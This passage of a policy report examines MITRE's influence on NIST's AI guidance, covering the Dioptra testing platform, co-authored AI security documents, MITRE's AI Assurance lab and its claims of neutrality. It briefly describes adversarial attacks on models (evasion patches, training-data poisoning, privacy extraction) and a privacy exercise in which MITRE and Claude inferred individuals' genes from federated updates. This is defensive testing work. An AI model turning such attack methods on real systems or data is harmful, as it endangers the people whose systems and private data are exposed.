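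NIST is also planning a version of the framework's guidance for critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026. MITRE runs a NIST-funded center on AI and infrastructure security, so it could contribute to that guidance under contract as well as through public comments.

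## MITRE's AI testing work and its claim to be neutral

NIST was free to ignore MITRE's written advice, but MITRE staff have also built testing software that NIST publishes under its own name. MITRE separately runs a laboratory that tests AI systems for federal agencies. Test results can help or hurt someone's product or plans, so it matters whom the tester depends on.

### How Dioptra works

Dioptra is free software for testing how well AI models withstand attacks and perform on other measures of trustworthiness. NIST released version 1.0 in July 2024, partly to support the Measure function of the AI RMF. *Motivation*, part of NIST's documentation for the software, divides attacks on predictive AI into three groups. Evasion attacks alter the model's input, for example with a printed patch that confuses an image classifier. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data so that the model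 learns something false. Privacy attacks extract details of the training data or the model itself.

Researchers have invented many defenses, but one that stops one attack on one model may fail elsewhere, and there are too many combinations to test by hand. In slides for a June 2026 webinar, NIST (2026) gave examples of five model designs, three sets of images and four attacks, which make 60 combinations even without defenses.

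Suppose a supermarket wants to know whether a printed patch could make its checkout camera mistake one fruit for another. Under the procedure in NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, its engineers would:

1. Write Python functions that load the fruit photos, train the model, add patches to the photos and score the model's answers.
2. Register these functions in Dioptra as a plugin.
3. Chain them into a workflow, so that each function passes its output to the next.
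4. Create an experiment and attach the workflow to it.
5. Run the experiment with the settings they want, such as the number of photos.

They would record the model's accuracy on ordinary photos and on patched ones. They could then repeat the test after adding a defense such as adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked photos with the correct labels. To use invented figures, accuracy on patched photos might rise from 40 to 80 percent while accuracy on ordinary photos falls from 95 to 92 percent. The supermarket could then decide whether the protection was worth the lost accuracy. NIST's *Task Graph* has a similar example, which also fixes the random-number generator's starting point so that chance has less effect on the comparison.

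Dioptra saves a snapshot of everything that went into an experiment so that another laboratory can repeat it. Its scope is fairly narrow in practice. It runs only Python code, and SC Media reported in 2024 that NIST had originally built it for attacks on image classifiers, though users could adapt it to other models, such as speech recognition. The demonstration planned for the 2026 webinar was still about evasion attacks, and the newest work involved a NIST model for finding errors in genetic data. Nothing public shows that CAISI uses Dioptra to test AI developers' models, so MITRE's work on the software doesn't imply that it takes part in those tests.

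### Who wrote Dioptra and NIST's AI security documents

NIST's data record for the software, *Dioptra Test Platform*, lists 15 authors, 11 from MITRE and four from NIST. James Glasbrenner of MITRE is listed first, and Harold Booth of NIST is the contact person. For the 2026 webinar, NIST scheduled Keith Manville of MITRE to present the software and to take questions with Glasbrenner.

MITRE employees also outnumber NIST's own staff on several documents about AI security. The earliest, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019 draft), sets out the shared vocabulary for attacks that MITRE presents as groundwork for NIST's standards. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025 draft) covers the technical and security lessons of building a chatbot for the center's own use. The most important for future guidance is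 probably the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a December 2025 draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI.

| Work | NIST authors | MITRE authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of attacks, 2019 draft | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Replacement taxonomy, 2023 draft | 1 | 0 | 1 |
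| Dioptra, 2024 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| NCCoE chatbot, 2025 draft | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Cyber AI Profile, 2025 draft | 2 | 7 | 0 |

These author lists are much better evidence of influence than the contracts or the consortium membership because they name the people who did the work, but they don't show who made the decisions. A NIST manager could have set the scope of a document, rejected half of a MITRE draft and been listed as one of nine authors. Most of the works with a majority of MITRE authors are also products of the NCCoE, which NIST pays MITRE to support, so they are weak evidence of how NIST writes its other AI guidance.

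NIST can give work to others, as it did with the 2019 taxonomy. In March 2023 it withdrew that draft and replaced it with *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), by Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. The final version of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, has four authors, none of whom worked on the 2019 draft. Some of MITRE's terms may have survived, but the change of authors weakens the claim that MITRE staff set the vocabulary for NIST's later standards.

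The Cyber AI Profile is unfinished too. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026. By November, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency had renamed it to match the order on "super intelligence" and was still reviewing comments. Marissa Dotter, one of its MITRE authors, also works on ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI. Ideas from ATLAS could therefore reach NIST's guidance through its drafters, without a formal comment from MITRE.

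MITRE does not control Dioptra. According to the license in NIST's *Dioptra*, contractors have licensed or assigned their copyright to NIST, which lets anyone use and adapt the software for free. MITRE's competitors in AI testing can therefore use the same tool.

### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

On March 25, 2024, MITRE (2024) announced the opening of its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia. "AI assurance" is MITRE's term for finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. MITRE offered federal agencies, "and soon private companies", an "objective, independent analysis" as a check on their own testing. The lab's staff can attack a system, evaluate a language model, or watch people use AI in a simulated workplace. Two rooms have instruments that record how people and AI systems work together, and a portable web-based tool automates the measurements.

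In slides from August 2024, MITRE (2024) described three completed evaluations. The most informative one tested a commercial microscope that uses AI to help pathologists find cancer and displays its results over the image. MITRE wrote software that simulated everyday problems, such as poor focus, uneven lighting, colored distortion from the lens and dark edges that hide cells. Under these conditions, the system had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE gave the company a report on the risks and possible remedies, and suggested refining the technology before clinical use.

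MITRE also evaluated systems that check passports and driver's licenses. It found that the systems did not always capture usable images, matched faces less well for some demographic groups and could accept falsified documents. It suggested checking documents against an online database where security matters most.

MITRE's third subject was a hospital robot that finds a patient's room, confirms the patient's identity and measures vital signs without contact. MITRE identified 58 risks and ranked misidentifying patients and getting lost as the most serious. It then added more identity checks and better navigation software. These changes were sensible, but MITRE had bought the robot and installed its own software on it, so it was in effect testing its own product. An outside evaluation would have been better evidence that the robot was safe.

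MITRE gave no error rates or sample sizes for any of the three evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how badly the microscope performed or whether the robot's fixes worked. No fuller public report has turned up. The lab still appeared to be operating in early 2026, when MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab* offered help with systems at any stage from idea to use in the field. MITRE's *AI Assurance* says the lab "sets the gold standard for AI assurance" and lists Dioptra and ATLAS as its tools. Three short summaries from 2024 are weak support for that claim, though agencies may have received detailed reports that they keep private.

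A privacy exercise that NIST ran in 2025 produced a more precise result. It concerned federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model by sending updates to it without sharing their genetic data. Attackers tried to work out individuals' identifying genes from those updates. On soybean data they got fewer than 10 percent right. The organizers gave a second problem, using dog data, separately to MITRE and to the AI model Claude. Both found a better way to represent the data, and accuracy reached up to 40 percent, according to NIST's webinar slides. Adding more noise to protect the data did not affect the attack's success. MITRE's testers are evidently skilled, although Claude's success on the same problem suggests that such skills are becoming easier to find.

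MITRE also hopes that other organizations will copy its lab. In March 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) published the results of pilot projects it had run with MITRE. NIH and MITRE found that medical researchers lacked standard methods for testing AI and were building their own tools at considerable cost, and they recommended an AI assurance lab for NIH. NIH may need such a lab, but MITRE helped diagnose the problem and then recommended a solution much like the one it already offers.

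### MITRE's case for neutrality

MITRE bases its claim to be neutral mainly on its lack of commercial interests. In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo to the next presidential administration, MITRE writes that it has no owners or shareholders, does not develop products, does not compete with industry and may not lobby. MITRE (2025) contrasts this with for-profit contractors, whose business motives, it says, can override their objectivity, and adds that FFRDCs inspire trust because they lack commercial conflicts of interest.

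MITRE also points to its position between government and industry. In its *Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker for the company calls MITRE "the trusted entity that can sit in the middle" of large public-private partnerships. Having several sponsors gives MITRE a wide view of how the government uses AI, and may also leave it freer to displease one of them.

The FFRDC rules support part of MITRE's case for its neutrality, since they require a center to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest. But MITRE argues as if neutrality were a single quality. A tester can be independent of the companies that sell AI and still depend heavily on the agencies that buy it. It can also have an interest in promoting its own methods, whichever company wins the sale.

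### Independence from AI companies

MITRE has no shareholders who would profit if it approved a particular company's model. It also told the microscope company something it presumably didn't want to hear. A commercial testing firm that depended on AI developers for repeat business would have more reason to be lenient.

MITRE does work closely with companies, though. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) thanks 16 organizations for helping to expand ATLAS, including Microsoft, which sells AI systems, and CrowdStrike and Fortinet, which sell security products. The project added more than 45 attack techniques and variants, over ten countermeasures and over 20 case studies. Companies that deal with attacks every day are an obvious source, and MITRE publishes the catalog for anyone to criticize. Any bias is most likely to be in what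 the catalog emphasizes, because security vendors might be quicker to report attacks that their products can stop, and AI developers might be slower to report failures of their own systems.

MITRE also worked with Microsoft to build Arsenal, a set of tools for trying out the attacks in ATLAS. MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a computing service for government and industry, runs on 248 NVIDIA chips, according to MITRE's *Supercharging Government Innovation* (2026). Buying NVIDIA's hardware is hardly a conflict of interest, since most of the AI industry does the same. The work with Microsoft matters more, and MITRE ought to disclose that work if it ever evaluates a Microsoft system for an agency.

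The statement that MITRE does not develop products also needs some qualification. MITRE says it licensed more than 200 technologies to over 800 businesses in ten years. Licensing an invention differs from selling a finished product, and many of the licenses may be cheap or free, but MITRE can still have a stake in the success of a technology that others bring to market.

Contractors have also complained that MITRE favors its own work over theirs. John Weiler, the critic whom Federal News Network quoted in 2019, said MITRE had helped engineer an Army intelligence system and then concluded in a study that no commercial product could meet the Army's needs. The software company Palantir sued and, in his account, proved that suitable products existed. If he is right, a company with no commercial owners can still misjudge the market, perhaps because it favors systems it helped design.

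The Professional Services Council also complained about FFRDCs, but in more measured terms. Its president, David Berteau, accepted that the government needs a "trusted agent" beside it as it decides what to buy. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, still lists competition with private firms, "mission creep" and agencies' oversight of the centers among lawmakers' concerns about FFRDCs in general.

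### The call for independent red teaming

MITRE's own interests are clearest in its July 2024 red-teaming memo. The first recommendation was that the government require independent parties to red-team high-risk AI before executive agencies buy it, and again while they use it. MITRE also wanted NIST and other agencies to write standards that would make red teaming mandatory for the government and relevant contractors. It suggested considering common methods such as ATLAS.

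MITRE had opened a laboratory offering AI red teaming four months earlier. The memo does not mention the lab, although the new requirement could have brought the lab a lot of work. Readers could see that MITRE had some stake in the subject, because the memo cites MITRE's earlier red-teaming work and credits it with ATLAS. The memo would have been better with a sentence disclosing that MITRE also provides red teaming.

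The recommendation may still be right. Developers have reasons to test their own systems leniently, and agencies often lack the staff to test those systems themselves. MITRE did not ask for an exclusive role, and it proposed seeking experts in both the public and private sectors. The FFRDC rules should limit how much of the work its centers could take, since many companies could do routine red teaming.

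But the ban on competing with private firms does not cover an FFRDC's parent organization. MITRE lists the lab separately from its six FFRDCs and planned to open it to private companies, so it is unclear which of the lab's projects the FFRDC rules apply to. A private testing company would have reason to worry about a rival that helps the government write its testing standards and may then offer to do the testing.

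The memo also leaves open what "independent" means. MITRE clearly qualifies if the tester only has to be separate from the developer. If the tester must also be separate from the agency that wants to buy the system, MITRE would be a poor choice for many of the agencies that sponsor its centers.

### Independence from government

Federal agencies decide whether to renew MITRE's centers, and they also have considerable control over what the centers work on. At the Defense Department, according to Gallo, the primary sponsor must approve all of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract. A sponsor could therefore avoid an unwelcome finding by not ordering the test, even if MITRE's staff were honest about everything they examined.

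The agencies also want to use more AI, and MITRE has adopted that goal. The first aim in MITRE's *Artificial Intelligence* is to "catalyze consequential AI use", meaning use in work with serious effects on people. NIST pays MITRE to run two centers meant to get industry to adopt AI agents. An evaluator with this mission might lean toward treating a risk as something to manage after deployment, even when the better advice would be not to deploy.

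MITRE could reasonably reply that good testing speeds up adoption by catching faults before they cause an expensive failure. Its second aim is to get the most value from AI "while protecting society from unacceptable risks". The acquisition rules also treat a long relationship with a sponsor as a source of objectivity, since a center with stable funding doesn't have to keep seeking new contracts. That argument is stronger for an engineer midway through a five-year agreement than for managers approaching a renewal.

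In 2019, MITRE cited a favorable Government Accountability Office review. By MITRE's own description, the review covered how the Defense Department assigns it work. A sound process for assigning work doesn't show that the resulting advice is independent of the department. No audit of MITRE's AI testing or of its work for NIST was found.

The strongest evidence that MITRE is independent of government would be a published evaluation in which it told a sponsor not to use an AI system the sponsor wanted. None of the lab's three public examples is such a case. The microscope belonged to a private company, the robot ran MITRE's software, and MITRE did not say who used or wanted the identity checks. MITRE may well have given agencies such advice in private, particularly about systems whose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

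In its 2024 memo, MITRE urged the government to publish reports on AI testing where appropriate. When a test is not sensitive, agencies could go further by having MITRE run it in Dioptra and releasing the experiment's files. Outsiders could then repeat the test without having to trust MITRE or the agency that paid for it.
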